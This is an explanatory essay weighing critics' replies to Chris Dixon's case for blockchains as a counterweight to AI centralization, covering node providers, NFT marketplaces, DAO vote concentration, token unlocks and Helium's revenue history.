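# Critics' replies to Chris Dixon's case for blockchains as a counterweight to AI centralization

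## What does Dixon claim, and which critics have answered him?

Chris Dixon is a venture capitalist and one of the best-known advocates of web3, a proposed version of the web that would run on blockchains. He founded two startups, SiteAdvisor and Hunch, and sold them to McAfee and eBay, according to the biography in a16z's *Future of Crypto, Blockchain & Web3 w/ Chris Dixon*. He then joined the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he has led the crypto funds since the first one launched in 2018. Those funds had raised $9.8 billion by May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In his book *Read Write Own: Building the Next Era of the Internet*, published in January 2024, Dixon argues that a few large companies have taken control of the internet and that blockchains can weaken that control. He also applies this argument to AI, which he expects to concentrate power further unless something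 counteracts it.

Most of Dixon's critics challenged his general thesis and said little or nothing about AI. Their objections still matter for AI because his AI argument rests on that thesis, but applying them to AI means drawing inferences beyond what the critics wrote.

### The basic terms

In *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Dixon gives the economist Tyler Cowen the example of a musician with a thousand loyal listeners who each pay $10 a month, or $10,000 in total. If the musician sells through a platform, the company that runs it keeps a share, called its take rate. Dixon puts Spotify's take rate at 30 percent and YouTube's at roughly 50, so the musician gets $7,000 or about $5,000, before any record label takes its cut. Leaving is hard because the listeners are on the platform, many of them for all the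 other musicians. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join. The musician also lacks data portability, the ability to move one's data and contacts to a rival service, and so would lose the list of followers by leaving.

The same musician could instead use a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers that add to it by following common rules rather than trusting one operator. A computer that stores and checks the record is a node. A listener's phone usually isn't one and reaches the blockchain through someone else's node. The record shows who holds which tokens, which are tradable units that sometimes carry a vote. Listeners pay in tokens. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds and moves tokens according to its code, passes the payment to the musician and keeps a small fee. The political scientist Dave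 Karpf notes in *Read Write Own, Reviewed* that Dixon approves of the 2.5 percent fee charged by the marketplace OpenSea. At that rate the musician would keep $9,750.

The musician could also sell a limited recording as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token that often points to an image or another item. The service might reward its first musicians and listeners with tokens and let token holders decide later changes by token voting, which counts votes per token held, not per person. If the company behind one app raises its fees, the musician can switch to another app that reads the same record and keep the same subscribers. A token network, which Dixon calls a "blockchain network", is an online service that runs on a blockchain and pays or governs its participants with tokens.

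Dixon places all this in a history of three eras. *The Read Write Own Manifesto*, an adapted excerpt from his book, dates the web of open protocols (web1, when people could read) to about 1990–2005 and the web of large platforms (web2, when they could also write) to about 2006–2020. In web3, they would own as well. Recentralization, the return of control to a few companies or holders in a system designed to spread it, would defeat the project.

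### The argument in five steps

Dixon's case is scattered over the book and several interviews. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Open protocols lost to subsidized corporate platforms. A protocol such as email, or RSS (a format for following many websites from one place), is a standard with no company behind it, so nobody pays its users' bills. In 2007 a video blogger could publish through RSS and pay for hosting, or use YouTube for free.
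2. Once the platforms had the users, they raised their take rates and changed their terms. App stores charge up to 30 percent on payments, which Dixon calls more than ten times the payment industry's norm.
3. AI pushes in the same direction. It favours companies with large amounts of data and capital, and chatbots that answer questions directly break the old exchange of content for search traffic.
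4. A token network can pay for growth as a company does while binding itself to rules as a company cannot. Its smart contracts can hold a treasury and spend it on attracting users, as YouTube did with free hosting. Its rules sit in software that no single owner can rewrite, so the low fees of the early years stay low.
5. Blockchains can therefore serve as a "counterbalancing force" against consolidation, including the consolidation that AI brings.

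The exchange in step 3 is the most concrete part of the AI case. In *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025), an interview by his colleague David George, Dixon describes an unwritten covenant between websites and search engines. The owner of a recipe site, for example, lets Google copy and index its pages and show snippets of them. In return, Google sends visitors, and the owner earns money from them through advertising or subscriptions. Google has sometimes broken the covenant by showing the answer on its own results page, as it did with song lyrics and travel information, but the arrangement mostly held.

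A chatbot that supplies a recipe sends almost nobody to recipe sites. The AI companies trained their systems on pages that people had published expecting traffic. Dixon's example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where he was once a board member. He told Cowen, from memory, that its traffic had fallen by about 80 percent. He fears the web will become like American television in the 1970s, with four channels and no way for a new site to find an audience. He also told George that the remedy need not involve crypto.

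Dixon made a second important concession in the same interview. He said that ChatGPT and Claude, for all their success, don't seem to have strong network effects and that users can switch between them fairly easily. But steps 1, 2 and 4 are about networks, services that dominate because everyone is already on them. If the big AI companies owe their position to money and data instead, a better way of launching networks wouldn't obviously weaken it. Step 5 therefore needs a further argument, and Dixon only begins one when he wonders whether AI products, which lack network effects, might combine with crypto, which is good at creating them.

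Dixon made a similar point to Cowen. Asked about AI and politics, he said that if he could pick one thing to improve the future of AI, it would be strong open-source AI. He meant in large part open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A government could then adjust a model to its own purposes instead of renting one from a foreign company. That doesn't require a blockchain. He also thought the underlying models might become a commodity, as common as mathematical software libraries, which would leave less concentration to counter.

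### What he has proposed for AI, and when

Dixon has four proposals for using blockchains on problems that AI creates or worsens:

- Payment and control for creators: an artist registers a work on a blockchain with terms attached, such as a 10 percent share of the revenue from any remix, and anyone may use it on those terms.
- Proof of who is human: a person proves their identity once, for instance with a passport or an iris scan, and receives a cryptographic credential that other services can check.
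- Records of where media came from: a blockchain stores a digital fingerprint of a photo or recording, so that later tampering shows.
- Shared computing: a network sends a startup's AI jobs to many people with spare machines and pays them for the use.

Dixon introduced the four proposals over time. The book has a chapter on the broken covenant and a promise that AI products could pay creators. His op-ed for Wired UK, dated 11 December 2024 and republished as a16z crypto's *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, covers creators, identity and media records. In it he also warns that the companies able to afford the most data and computing will grow even stronger. The op-ed leaves out shared computing, the only one of the four proposals that concerns the resources for building AI. Dixon added it in the interview with George of 20 February 2025, where he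 named Gensyn, a computing network in which a16z had invested. He stated the whole argument most clearly in the conversation with Cowen, recorded on 26 March 2025, though he cautiously called blockchains a "potential" counterbalancing force.

His statements from 2026 are more modest. In February he answered people who were declaring *Read Write Own* a failure. In a16z crypto's *The long game for crypto*, he admits that uses outside finance have not taken off. He explains this by arguing that hundreds of millions of people may first have to come to blockchains for payments and savings before media, gaming or AI applications find users. Tomlin (2026), in *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk*, cites a16z's 2025 estimate of 40 to 70 million monthly active crypto users. On Dixon's timetable, then, the counterweight to AI arrives only after a mass adoption that was still a long way off in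 2025, and AI companies have no reason to wait for it.

In May the firm closed a fifth crypto fund of $2.2 billion. Its announcement, as quoted by The Defiant, anticipated software agents that buy computing and data on a user's behalf. A spokesperson told Fortune that the fund was "100% dedicated" to crypto founders. But on 22 October a16z Crypto dropped that exclusive focus, renaming itself a16z Frontier and widening its scope to AI and robotics. Grigera Naón (2026) reports the change alongside the May statement in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops 'crypto' from name of blockchain fund*.

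Dixon explained the change in *a16z Frontier* (2026). He wrote that blockchains will play a "significant role" in the AI wave, and described that role as moving money, letting machines pay one another and helping new networks get started. The post does not mention his earlier argument for blockchains as a check on the AI companies. It would be a mistake to treat the omission as a retraction, since the post is a pitch to founders and Dixon promises in it to keep investing in crypto.

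### The critics

Molly White, a software engineer who keeps a public record of crypto failures, reviewed the book in early 2024. Her review, *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own* in Citation Needed, is the most detailed attack on it. White agrees that a few companies have too much power over the web, but disagrees that blockchains are the cure. She credits Dixon with noticing that the usual ways of funding web companies enrich a small group of investors and founders, but complains that he then drops the subject. She writes little about AI, though she lists paying creators and countering deepfakes among the uses he proposes, and criticizes him for ignoring the blockchain projects that have already tried such things and failed.

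One of White's remarks on AI has held up, though. Dixon often says that new kinds of computing take decades to mature, as AI did. White replied that language models had been waiting for better hardware, that blockchains face no such hurdle, and that Dixon never explains what they are waiting for. Dixon repeated the comparison in February 2026, noting that the first paper on neural networks dates from 1943. By then he attributed the delay to too few users, too little trust and no clear law on tokens. That addresses White's last point, but a prediction about adoption is much weaker evidence than a working product.

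Karpf's review followed White's by a couple of weeks. He too mentions AI only in passing, mostly to mock Dixon for presenting blockchains as the bet that the establishment overlooks while everyone else chases AI. He criticizes the book's ideas about money and its history of the web. Karpf points out that the early internet was closed to commerce until 1995, and that publicly funded scientists built its protocols when nobody was getting rich from them. He attributes the later rise of the platforms largely to the US government, which in effect stopped enforcing antitrust law after it walked away from the Microsoft case in 2001.

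White also disputes the history, because much of the podcast industry still relies on RSS, which Dixon calls dead. Her example shows that an open protocol can survive, but not that it could have held a mass audience against YouTube, so it weakens step 1 without refuting it. Karpf's point is more serious because, if lax enforcement let the platforms take over, stricter enforcement is an alternative remedy. It could also apply to AI companies, although Karpf doesn't say so. Dixon accepts that regulation may be part of the answer but worries that it tends to entrench the companies that can afford to comply.

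Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded the messaging app Signal, published his essay *My first impressions of web3* in January 2022, two years before the book, so he was not replying to it. After building some web3 applications to see how they worked, he disputed the claim that web3 is decentralized. He did not discuss AI. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has since 2015 made his main argument that the big platforms win because users prefer them. Cowen put much the same objection to Dixon, who granted that the platforms had offered the better product and said subsidies were a large part of the reason. Haseeb Qureshi also has doubts, but he is a partner at the crypto venture firm Dragonfly, so hostility towards crypto can't explain them.

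Roberts (2024) reviewed the book more favorably in Fortune. *In 'Read Write Own,' venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case* called it the "most elegant and sophisticated argument for blockchain to date" and recommended it as a history of computing. But like the hostile reviewers, Roberts faulted Dixon for not asking why blockchains were taking so long to catch on and for passing over a16z's own failed investments.

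Dixon's AI argument depends on three conditions. Control of token networks has to stay spread out, or the networks become another set of powerful intermediaries. The gains have to reach users, not just the investors who bought tokens early. And the tools have to affect the sources of AI power, which by Dixon's own account are data, capital and models. A network could meet the first two conditions and pay musicians well for decades without weakening the largest AI companies.

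## Do blockchain networks end up under central control again?

In *My first impressions of web3* (January 2022), Marlinspike wrote that blockchain networks had already ended up under central control again. He started from two premises about why the early web gave way to platforms.

Marlinspike's first argument is that people don't want to run their own servers and never will. The designers of web1 expected everyone to have a personal web server and mail server. Almost nobody wanted one, and the companies that offered to run servers for people became the platforms. He adds that even organizations that build software full time would rather not run their own.

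His second premise is that a protocol changes much more slowly than a platform. Email was still unencrypted after more than thirty years, while WhatsApp went from no encryption to full end-to-end encryption in one year. A company can decide to change its product on its own, but changing a protocol requires its many independent users to agree.

This second premise conflicts with Dixon's view that open protocols lost mainly because they lacked subsidies. Marlinspike writes, "This isn't a funding issue." If he is right, a token network could be well funded and still fall behind, because money doesn't make it easier for thousands of strangers to agree on an upgrade.

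### What Marlinspike built

To see how web3 worked in practice, he made two apps on Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts most web3 projects. Autonomous Art let anyone pay to add to a collective picture. The price rose over time, and the money went to earlier contributors. First Derivative let people create and trade tokens that tracked the value of an existing NFT.

Both apps were ordinary websites. Only their data and the rules for changing it were stored on the blockchain. To fetch these, the app sent each request to a company that runs nodes commercially, and nearly every app used either Infura or Alchemy. The app displayed the company's answer without checking it against the blockchain. The company didn't sign its answers, so a user who received a false one couldn't prove it later. The two companies could also see almost everything that people looked up.

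He also saw the second premise at work in First Derivative. He wanted to charge a percentage of the underlying NFT's value, but that figure was on the marketplace OpenSea, not on the blockchain.

Marlinspike then made an NFT. Storing an image on a blockchain costs too much for most purposes, so an NFT usually contains only a web address for the image. The NFT standard didn't require a digital fingerprint of the image, so whoever controls the server can swap the picture at any time. Marlinspike set up his server to send different pictures to different viewers, so his NFT showed one image on OpenSea, another on the rival marketplace Rarible, and a large poop emoji in the buyer's wallet.

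After a few days OpenSea removed the NFT without explanation. It also disappeared from every crypto wallet on his device, although the token was still on the blockchain and he still owned it. A wallet stores the secret keys that let an owner move tokens, but not a copy of the blockchain, so the popular wallet MetaMask fetched users' balances from Infura, their recent transactions from a company called Etherscan and their NFTs from OpenSea. Once OpenSea stopped supplying data on his NFT, MetaMask couldn't display it.

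Marlinspike based this finding on one NFT, which he made to look for problems. But the finding doesn't depend on a large sample, since he could read the wallet's requests and see where they went. It doesn't show whether the arrangement was permanent.

### Does it matter if users can leave?

Dixon answered within a day. He accepted that web3 would have centralized services but said critics should ask about switching costs instead. In *How web3 data portability reduces the power of centralized services*, he described OpenSea as a way to view data that users hold themselves. He thought their freedom to switch explained why OpenSea's fee was so low.

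As proof, Dixon linked to his own collection on OpenSea and on two other services, one of them Rainbow. But according to Marlinspike, the Rainbow wallet worked the same way as MetaMask. Rainbow may therefore have been displaying OpenSea's data, which is the problem Marlinspike had described.

Two weeks later, Dixon made the argument more carefully in a second thread, *Web3 critics misunderstand decentralization* (2022), where he asks who owns the network effects. People who leave Twitter lose their followers, so Twitter owns the network effect, but people who switch web hosts keep their visitors because they own their domain name and can point it at the new host. The domain name system is a public good in this sense, and hosting companies have to treat their customers well because those customers can leave. Dixon expects blockchains to do the same for social networks and marketplaces.

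He ends that thread by admitting that most people didn't bother to buy a domain name around 2007 to 2009, when RSS was competing with the social networks. A domain name would have let them keep control of their audience, but joining a social network was much easier. This admission is very close to Marlinspike's first premise.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told Marlinspike that web3 had a "missing middle" between easy tools that were centralized and decentralized tools that were hard to use, and that new cryptography was about to fill the gap (Battelle Media, 2022). *Signal's Moxie Marlinspike blasts Web3* (Barrett, 2022) quotes a longer reply in which Buterin called the criticism correct about the present and blamed limited funding and technical resources.

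The new cryptography included light clients, programs that can run on a phone and check a server's answer without storing the whole blockchain. *In response to Moxie's doubts on web3, and about ultra light clients*, a blog post from the same week, explains one version for blockchains in which a committee of nodes signs every new block. When Infura answers a question, it also sends a proof that links the answer to a block. The phone, which needs only the committee's current public keys, checks that a large majority of the committee signed that block. Infura can still refuse to answer, but the phone will catch a false answer unless most of the committee is dishonest too.

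A light client would have let Marlinspike's apps check the answers they received. It wouldn't have stopped the picture from changing, because the picture was never on the blockchain, and it can't make OpenSea list anything. The post also concedes that developers will adopt light clients only if users care, and Marlinspike guessed that they don't.

So far he has been closer to the truth about this than Buterin. In December 2023, Buterin himself complained that many projects had moved away from decentralization, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says original Web3 visions have ‘faded into the background’* (2023). By January 2026, four years after the "missing middle", he was still describing the same fault. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum may finally kill “trust me” wallets in 2026* summarizes his view: the blockchain itself still required no trust, but wallets relied on central providers to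 do the checking. His remedy was to make verification the default, using a light client called Helios and a wallet project called Kohaku. It is unclear how many wallets verify what they receive, but his goal suggests that verification was not yet the default.

Inconsistent software, as well as user indifference, can lead back to central control. According to *Ethereum needs Standards-Punk*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, nodes running different software sometimes return different results for the same basic query about past transfers. Developers who need correct results then turn to the few providers they know to be reliable.

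### OpenSea, Blur and the power of demand

A few days before Marlinspike, Thompson had argued in Stratechery's *OpenSea, Web3, and Aggregation Theory* that portable data might not weaken a platform at all. The article starts with two bans by OpenSea, which had frozen trading in $2.2 million worth of NFTs that their owners reported stolen and banned a collection of mirror-image copies of the popular Bored Apes. The holders still had their tokens and could sell them elsewhere, but most buyers were on OpenSea, so a banned NFT was worth less.

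Thompson sees the same pattern in Google and Facebook. They are powerful because users go to them by habit or preference, even though switching to a competitor is easy, and suppliers have to follow the users. A blockchain opens up supply, since anyone can list any token, but it does not change where users choose to go. Thompson therefore expected most users to seldom need the "escape hatch" of being able to leave. Investors seemed to agree, as they had just valued OpenSea at $13 billion.

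Competition between Blur and OpenSea soon tested the two theories. Blur opened in October 2022 with no trading fee and low royalties, the payments artists receive when someone resells their work. It also gave active traders free tokens. Around the time of its first big handout, on 14 February 2023, Blur's share of trading volume reached 80 percent and OpenSea's fell to 15.5 percent, according to figures from the crypto firm Galaxy cited in Blockworks' *Blur’s Airdrop Shaped Inorganic Surge in 2023 NFT Trading*. Three days after the handout, OpenSea cut its 2.5 percent fee to zero for a limited time and made royalties optional for most existing collections (Thomas, 2023).

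OpenSea's experience supports Dixon's argument fairly well. Thirteen months after it was valued at $13 billion, OpenSea had to give up its main source of income because its customers could take their NFTs to a competitor. It's hard to imagine a rival video site forcing YouTube to do that within four months. Thompson had written that easy alternatives don't make Google less profitable, but they clearly made OpenSea less profitable.

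Thompson's theory still explains part of what happened. OpenSea kept the most users, with 317,000 traders in February 2023 according to Fortune. Trading volume moved to Blur because heavy traders did, and Galaxy thought most of them wanted the free tokens. The market also didn't become less concentrated. Blur replaced OpenSea as the dominant marketplace, though it was in a weaker position to charge fees. In August 2023 Blur still had over 70 percent of daily volume on Ethereum, Fortune (2023) reported.

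The artists paid for much of this competition. Royalties were usually 5 to 10 percent of the sale price, but OpenSea now enforced only 0.5 percent on collections without technical protection, according to Blockhead's *OpenSea Offers Zero NFT Fees Following Blur Competition* (2023). If an NFT resold for $1,000 and the artist had asked for 5 percent, the artist received $50 and OpenSea $25 before the change. Afterwards, the artist might receive $5 and OpenSea received nothing. OpenSea said that full royalties were no longer being paid on about 80 percent of the whole market's volume. Total royalties had already fallen when NFT prices collapsed in 2022, so Blur did not cause all of the decline.

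Marlinspike had noticed a year earlier that the NFT standard does not specify royalties and that it was too late to add them, so OpenSea ran royalties through its own system. The royalties looked like a right recorded on a blockchain, but they depended on OpenSea's policy, which the company dropped under pressure. Newer collections could use code that enforced royalties, but as Blur complained in Blockworks' *Blurring the Battle Lines on OpenSea Royalties for NFT Creators*, a creator could collect in full on OpenSea or on Blur, but not on both. Dixon's proposal that artists should earn a share of AI remixes would face the same difficulty, because the terms are easy to record but somebody has to make the buyer's software follow them.

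### Who can change the rules?

Switching apps doesn't help much if the rules of the underlying network change for everybody. White points out in Citation Needed that Dixon writes of "inviolable rules in software" but elsewhere describes communities agreeing to change that software. She adds that a small group can capture this kind of consensus.

She is right about the contradiction, although some smart contracts can't be altered. Many others include a procedure for replacing parts of their own code. Uniswap, a large token exchange, works like this. If a proposal wins a majority and enough token holders take part, the new code takes effect automatically after a two-day delay. The software guarantees that the network will carry out the result, but this only reassures people who can influence the vote.

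Suppose a network has 1,000 holders and a million tokens. Five investors together own 55 percent, or 110,000 tokens each. The other 995 holders share 450,000 tokens, about 452 each.

| Who votes | Investors' votes | Small holders' votes | Investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 550,000 | 450,000 | 55% |
| All five investors and a tenth of the small holders | 550,000 | 45,000 | 92% |
| One investor and a tenth of the small holders | 110,000 | 45,000 | 71% |

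If the five agree, they can outvote everyone else even at full turnout. When turnout is low, a single investor can outvote about a hundred people who all disagree. Defeating that investor would take 244 small holders voting together.

In many blockchain networks, a few token holders control most of the votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent measurement. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is the body of token holders that governs a network. The researchers chose 48 active DAOs on Ethereum with large treasuries, read the code that sets their voting rules, and used their own node to record who held the tokens on 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the DAOs require holders to register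 before they vote, and on average only 21 percent of the eligible tokens had been registered.

These figures count wallets rather than people. They can understate concentration if one investor uses several wallets, and overstate it if an exchange keeps tokens for thousands of customers in one. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, used data from 2022 and 2023 and found that the top 100 holders owned over 80 percent of the tokens in each of four large networks. But many of those wallets belonged to exchanges or to the networks themselves, and the researchers couldn't identify about a third of the top voters.

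Dixon's firm, a16z, took part in one of the best-documented votes. In February 2023, holders of Uniswap's token voted on whether to open the exchange on BNB Chain, a blockchain operated by Binance. The proposal relied on a service called Wormhole to carry messages between blockchains. a16z, Uniswap's largest investor, preferred LayerZero, a company in which it had also invested. The firm said it was concerned about security, since hackers had stolen $326 million from Wormhole the year before, according to CoinDesk's *Uniswap Vote on BNB Deployment* (2023).

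a16z cast 15 million votes against the proposal and lost. The official record, 0xPlasma Labs' *Deploy Uniswap V3 on BNB Chain*, shows 55,880,028 votes for and 28,466,755 against, or 66 percent to 34. More than half of the opposition came from one firm. Without it, the proposal would have won by about 81 percent to 19.

The result is evidence against the claim that the biggest investor always gets its way, but a16z came closer to winning than the final vote suggests. In an earlier poll to choose between the services, Wormhole beat LayerZero by 28 million votes to 17 million. a16z wrote on Uniswap's forum that it would have given LayerZero 15 million votes but was technically unable to. With those votes, LayerZero would have won by 32 million to 28 million.

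a16z also owned far more tokens than it voted with. Blockworks' *Uniswap Coming to BNB Chain?* put its holdings at roughly 64 million, which is more than the entire winning side. It had delegated most of them, meaning that it let others, such as student blockchain clubs, cast the votes. The club at the University of Michigan cast 3.5 million votes in favor of the proposal, against a16z's wishes. A Blockworks analyst saw this as a good sign for decentralization. It does speak well of how a16z behaved on that occasion, but an owner can take delegated votes back, so the other holders were relying on the restraint of one firm.

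In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious of the delegates. They studied 48 Uniswap votes between September 2020 and April 2022 and found that the largest voter cast 46 percent of the votes on average. In the eleven final-stage votes in which a16z took part, a delegate affiliated with the firm opposed it only once. The researchers suspect "window-dressing". Their evidence for that is thin, because they also found that large voters with no ties to a16z agreed with one another about as often, but the concentration of votes is much harder to dispute.

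Holders who lose a vote can still copy the code and start again. SushiSwap did this to Uniswap in 2020 and took many of its users, so the threat is credible. But Uniswap released its third version under a business license that kept competitors from copying the code until April 2023. This ordinary legal monopoly fits badly with Dixon's description of these networks as public goods.

Votes can also be bought. In August 2026 an attacker bought most of the governance tokens of Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, and used their votes to take control of its vaults. The attacker took about $8.5 million, or 68 percent of the assets on the platform, according to White's site Web3 Is Going Just Great. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) noted that Term had a seven-day delay and a veto for such proposals, but that neither stopped the theft.

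One defense against this is staking, which requires voters to lock up their tokens for a set period, so an attacker can't buy in, rob the treasury and sell before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO in their sample that used staking. But on some networks full voting power requires a lock of four years, and most people don't want to tie up their money for that long, just as they don't want to run servers. Companies now lock up tokens for them and keep the votes. One, Convex, controls 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, a large token exchange, and another, Aura, controls 65 percent in Balancer.

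A lock also does little to deter a long-term buyer. A large AI company that wanted to steer a token network could buy the votes openly and hold them for years, though none of these critics discusses this possibility.

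## Do users or investors gain from token networks?

In December 2021 Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, told web3's supporters that they didn't own it. "The VCs and their LPs do," he wrote, meaning venture capitalists and the limited partners whose money they invest. Dixon, by contrast, claims that token networks spread ownership to the people who use and build them. Comparing how many tokens users and investors get helps in judging between these claims, but it matters more what each group paid for its tokens and whose money it receives when it sells them.

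### How early investors make money

A network usually sells tokens privately to investors before the public can buy any. Professional investors pay much less than the public does, according to Delphi Digital's *The Curious Case of Token Unlocks*. In return, they accept a lock-up. Keyrock's *From Locked to Liquidity* describes typical terms, under which investors receive nothing for the first year, then a large batch at once, then the rest steadily until the end of the fourth year.

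Suppose a network creates 1 billion tokens. Investors buy 200 million of them at 5 cents each. On the first day of public trading, the price is $1, and the public buys 50 million. The network gives 50 million to its early users and keeps the rest for its team and later rewards. By the time the investors can sell, the price has fallen to 30 cents.

| Group | Tokens | Paid | Value at $1 | Value at 30 cents |
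|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors | 200 million | $10 million | $200 million | $60 million |
| First-day buyers | 50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| Early users | 50 million | nothing | $50 million | $15 million |

The investors didn't sell at $1, but their tokens are still worth six times what they paid, while the first-day buyers have lost 70 percent. The investors would get less than $60 million if they sold, because selling that many tokens would push the price down. They lose money only if the price drops below 5 cents.

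Early users also profit, as Dixon emphasizes. But if nobody pays to use the network, the only money coming in is from people who buy tokens, so every dollar that investors and users take out came from a later buyer. If the network instead earns $20 million a year in fees, it can spend that money on buying back tokens, and holders can profit without a later buyer having to lose.

Early investors in ordinary startups also buy cheaply and sell to the public later. The venture capitalist Tunguz points out that insiders own about 80 percent of a typical startup when it goes public, whereas the early convention in crypto was to give them 20 percent of the tokens. Ethereum's insiders started with 15 percent. Newer networks have given insiders more, but Dixon can fairly say that token networks share ownership more widely than most technology companies.

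### What insiders get and what buyers lose

Tokenomist's *Standardizing Token Allocations* (2025) sorts networks' token allocations into common categories and counts founders, teams and private investors as insiders. Insiders' average share is highest, at just over 51 percent, in liquid staking services, which let people keep trading while their tokens are locked up to help secure a blockchain. The community's average share is highest in derivatives trading, at about 49 percent. So Dorsey was wrong if he meant that insiders usually get most of the tokens, but the community doesn't average a majority in any sector. Much of the remainder goes to treasuries and similar reserves.

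Insiders receive a smaller share of the tokens released. Networks released $97.43 billion worth of tokens in 2025, of which insiders received $18.77 billion, or 19 percent, according to Tokenomist's *2025 Token Unlocks Review* (2026). Iyer (2026), in *Most Token Unlocks Don't Move the Market*, puts investors' share of releases in 2026 up to 19 August at under 4 percent, or $780 million of at least $21 billion. But 77 percent of that total comes from four sources, the largest being newly mined bitcoin and the reserves of the payments company Ripple. Without those four sources, investors' share would be about 16 percent, assuming investors received none of the tokens they released.

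People who bought new tokens on the open market in 2025 mostly did badly. Blockworks' *The year new tokens died* (2025) cites a count of 117 launches in which the median token had lost about 71 percent of its launch valuation and only 17 had gained. The Defiant's *Only 1 in 10 Weak Token Launches Recovered in 2025* (2026) reports a separate study by the crypto firm Arrakis, which found that about 85 percent of 125 newly launched tokens ended the year below their first price.

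Nearly two-thirds of the tokens in the Arrakis study had already fallen in price after a week, when a typical lock-up would have kept venture capitalists from selling for most of another year. Somebody else was selling, quite possibly users who had just received free tokens. Neither study measures returns from the price that private investors paid, so neither shows how much those investors made.

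### Helium, then and now

White complains in Citation Needed that Dixon's book doesn't identify one blockchain project that has provided a non-speculative service at any kind of scale. She says the closest he comes is Helium, a wireless network in which a16z has invested.

Helium pays ordinary people in a token called HNT to provide wireless coverage. They bought hotspots, for about $500 each, to connect devices such as pet trackers and flood meters. Customers pay for data with credits that have a fixed dollar price. Creating credits requires destroying HNT of the same value, so customers' payments reduce the supply of tokens and should benefit everyone who holds them.

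There were hardly any such payments in September 2022. Schwartz (2022), in *Embattled Helium is attempting a second act as a crypto-powered mobile network*, reported that customers had spent $1,151.07 on data in 30 days. Nova Labs, the company behind Helium, was valued at $1.2 billion. White compares the two figures. At that rate, the fees would take about 87,000 years to equal the valuation.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because Nova Labs didn't collect the fees, and its investors were betting on the company's other plans, which included a mobile phone service. A better comparison is between the fees and the value of all HNT, which was around $670 million according to Fortune (2022). That equals more than 48,000 years of data fees, so White's conclusion still holds.

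By then the early participants had done well. Schwartz cites a Forbes investigation that found insiders had mined half of all HNT in the network's first three months. Nova's investors and early employees also received a share of all new tokens. When Helium's *Return to HNT* proposed redirecting that share to other participants, it stood at 30 percent and was due to fall every year until it reached 15. One early hotspot owner, Max Gold, made about $16,000 in one month in 2021. By September 2022 the same hotspot earned about $10 a month, because the token had lost over 90 percent of its value and far more people were sharing the rewards. Consumers had spent roughly $500 million on hotspots.

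Helium has since found paying customers in phone companies, which use it to carry some of their subscribers' data over nearby Wi-Fi. Blockworks Advisory's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) gives an average of 2.88 million daily users and revenue of $3.35 million for the quarter. Helium's separate network for trackers and meters, which White was writing about, brought in only $23,100 of that, or $7,700 a month.

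The quarterly total overstates what Helium now earns. In early June, Helium cut its price from 50 cents per gigabyte to about 10 cents. Its chief executive said this removed "an effective subsidy" and matched what carriers pay. Daily revenue fell from about $47,000 to $9,500, which is still about $285,000 a month, nearly 250 times the figure White quoted. Her criticism was right about Helium in 2022, but the claim that nobody uses the service is now out of date.

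But Helium's success doesn't look much like the one Dixon described, because it has become a supplier to big phone companies. In February 2025 he told George that Helium "competes with Verizon and AT&T" and praised its $20 phone plan (George and Dixon). In June 2026 Helium sold the phone service to Noble Mobile, a company founded by Andrew Yang. AT&T now sends traffic to Helium, and two carriers account for almost all of the network's business. *Helium moves up market* (Fellah, 2026) reports that by November Helium was also offering carriers tools for controlling connection quality.

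People who bought HNT at its peak did not recover their losses when customers arrived. Blockworks Advisory's figures imply an average price of about 74 cents in the second quarter of 2026, which would make all HNT in circulation worth about $135 million. In November 2021, it was worth over $5 billion, with far less paid use. Hotspot owners aren't earning much on average either. Even if all the new HNT issued that quarter had gone to the roughly 11,900 people and businesses running mobile hotspots, they would have averaged about $42 a month each.

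Token holders also depend on Nova Labs' decisions. In August 2025 Nova began using its phone subscribers' payments, an estimated $2.3 million a month according to Blockworks, to buy and destroy HNT. These purchases supplied $2.9 million of Helium's $5.2 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Blockworks Advisory's *Helium Token Holder Report Q4 2025* (2026). In January 2026 Nova's founder, Amir Haleem, ended the purchases, saying the network had in effect poured revenue "into a hole", the crypto news site SolanaFloor reported.

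Then in June Helium proposed creating about 141 million HNT over three years, equal to 77 percent of the existing supply, to pay for operations and growth. Nova Labs would administer the money. HNT fell more than 56 percent in a week, according to SolanaFloor. In a question session that HeliumGeek (2026) summarizes, the team argued that selling shares in Nova instead would have increased the tension between the company's value and the token's. A share sale would also have diluted Nova's owners. The new tokens dilute HNT holders instead, so someone with 1 percent of all HNT would end up with about 0.56 percent, before counting other tokens created or destroyed.

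Voters approved the plan in early July. Only people who lock up their HNT can vote, and they held under 7 percent of the supply. As a safeguard, the plan lets a council with a majority of community-elected members call a vote to reduce or stop the program.

### Wages, casinos and take rates

Karpf is less concerned with who gets the tokens than with what it's like to rely on them for income. Dixon writes approvingly that blockchain networks turn jobs inside companies into tasks for outside developers. Karpf imagines one of those developers with rent due next month. The tokens cover the rent if the project succeeds, but otherwise the developer has done the work and can't pay it. A billionaire investor with many bets can absorb a failed one, but most people have only one income.

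A developer who sells the tokens on the day they arrive avoids some of this risk, but next month's tokens may still buy less. Gold's hotspot shows how large that risk can be. In July, Helium's voters in effect conceded Karpf's point by approving a plan that includes a minimum reward for hotspot owners set in dollars, at 5 cents per gigabyte.

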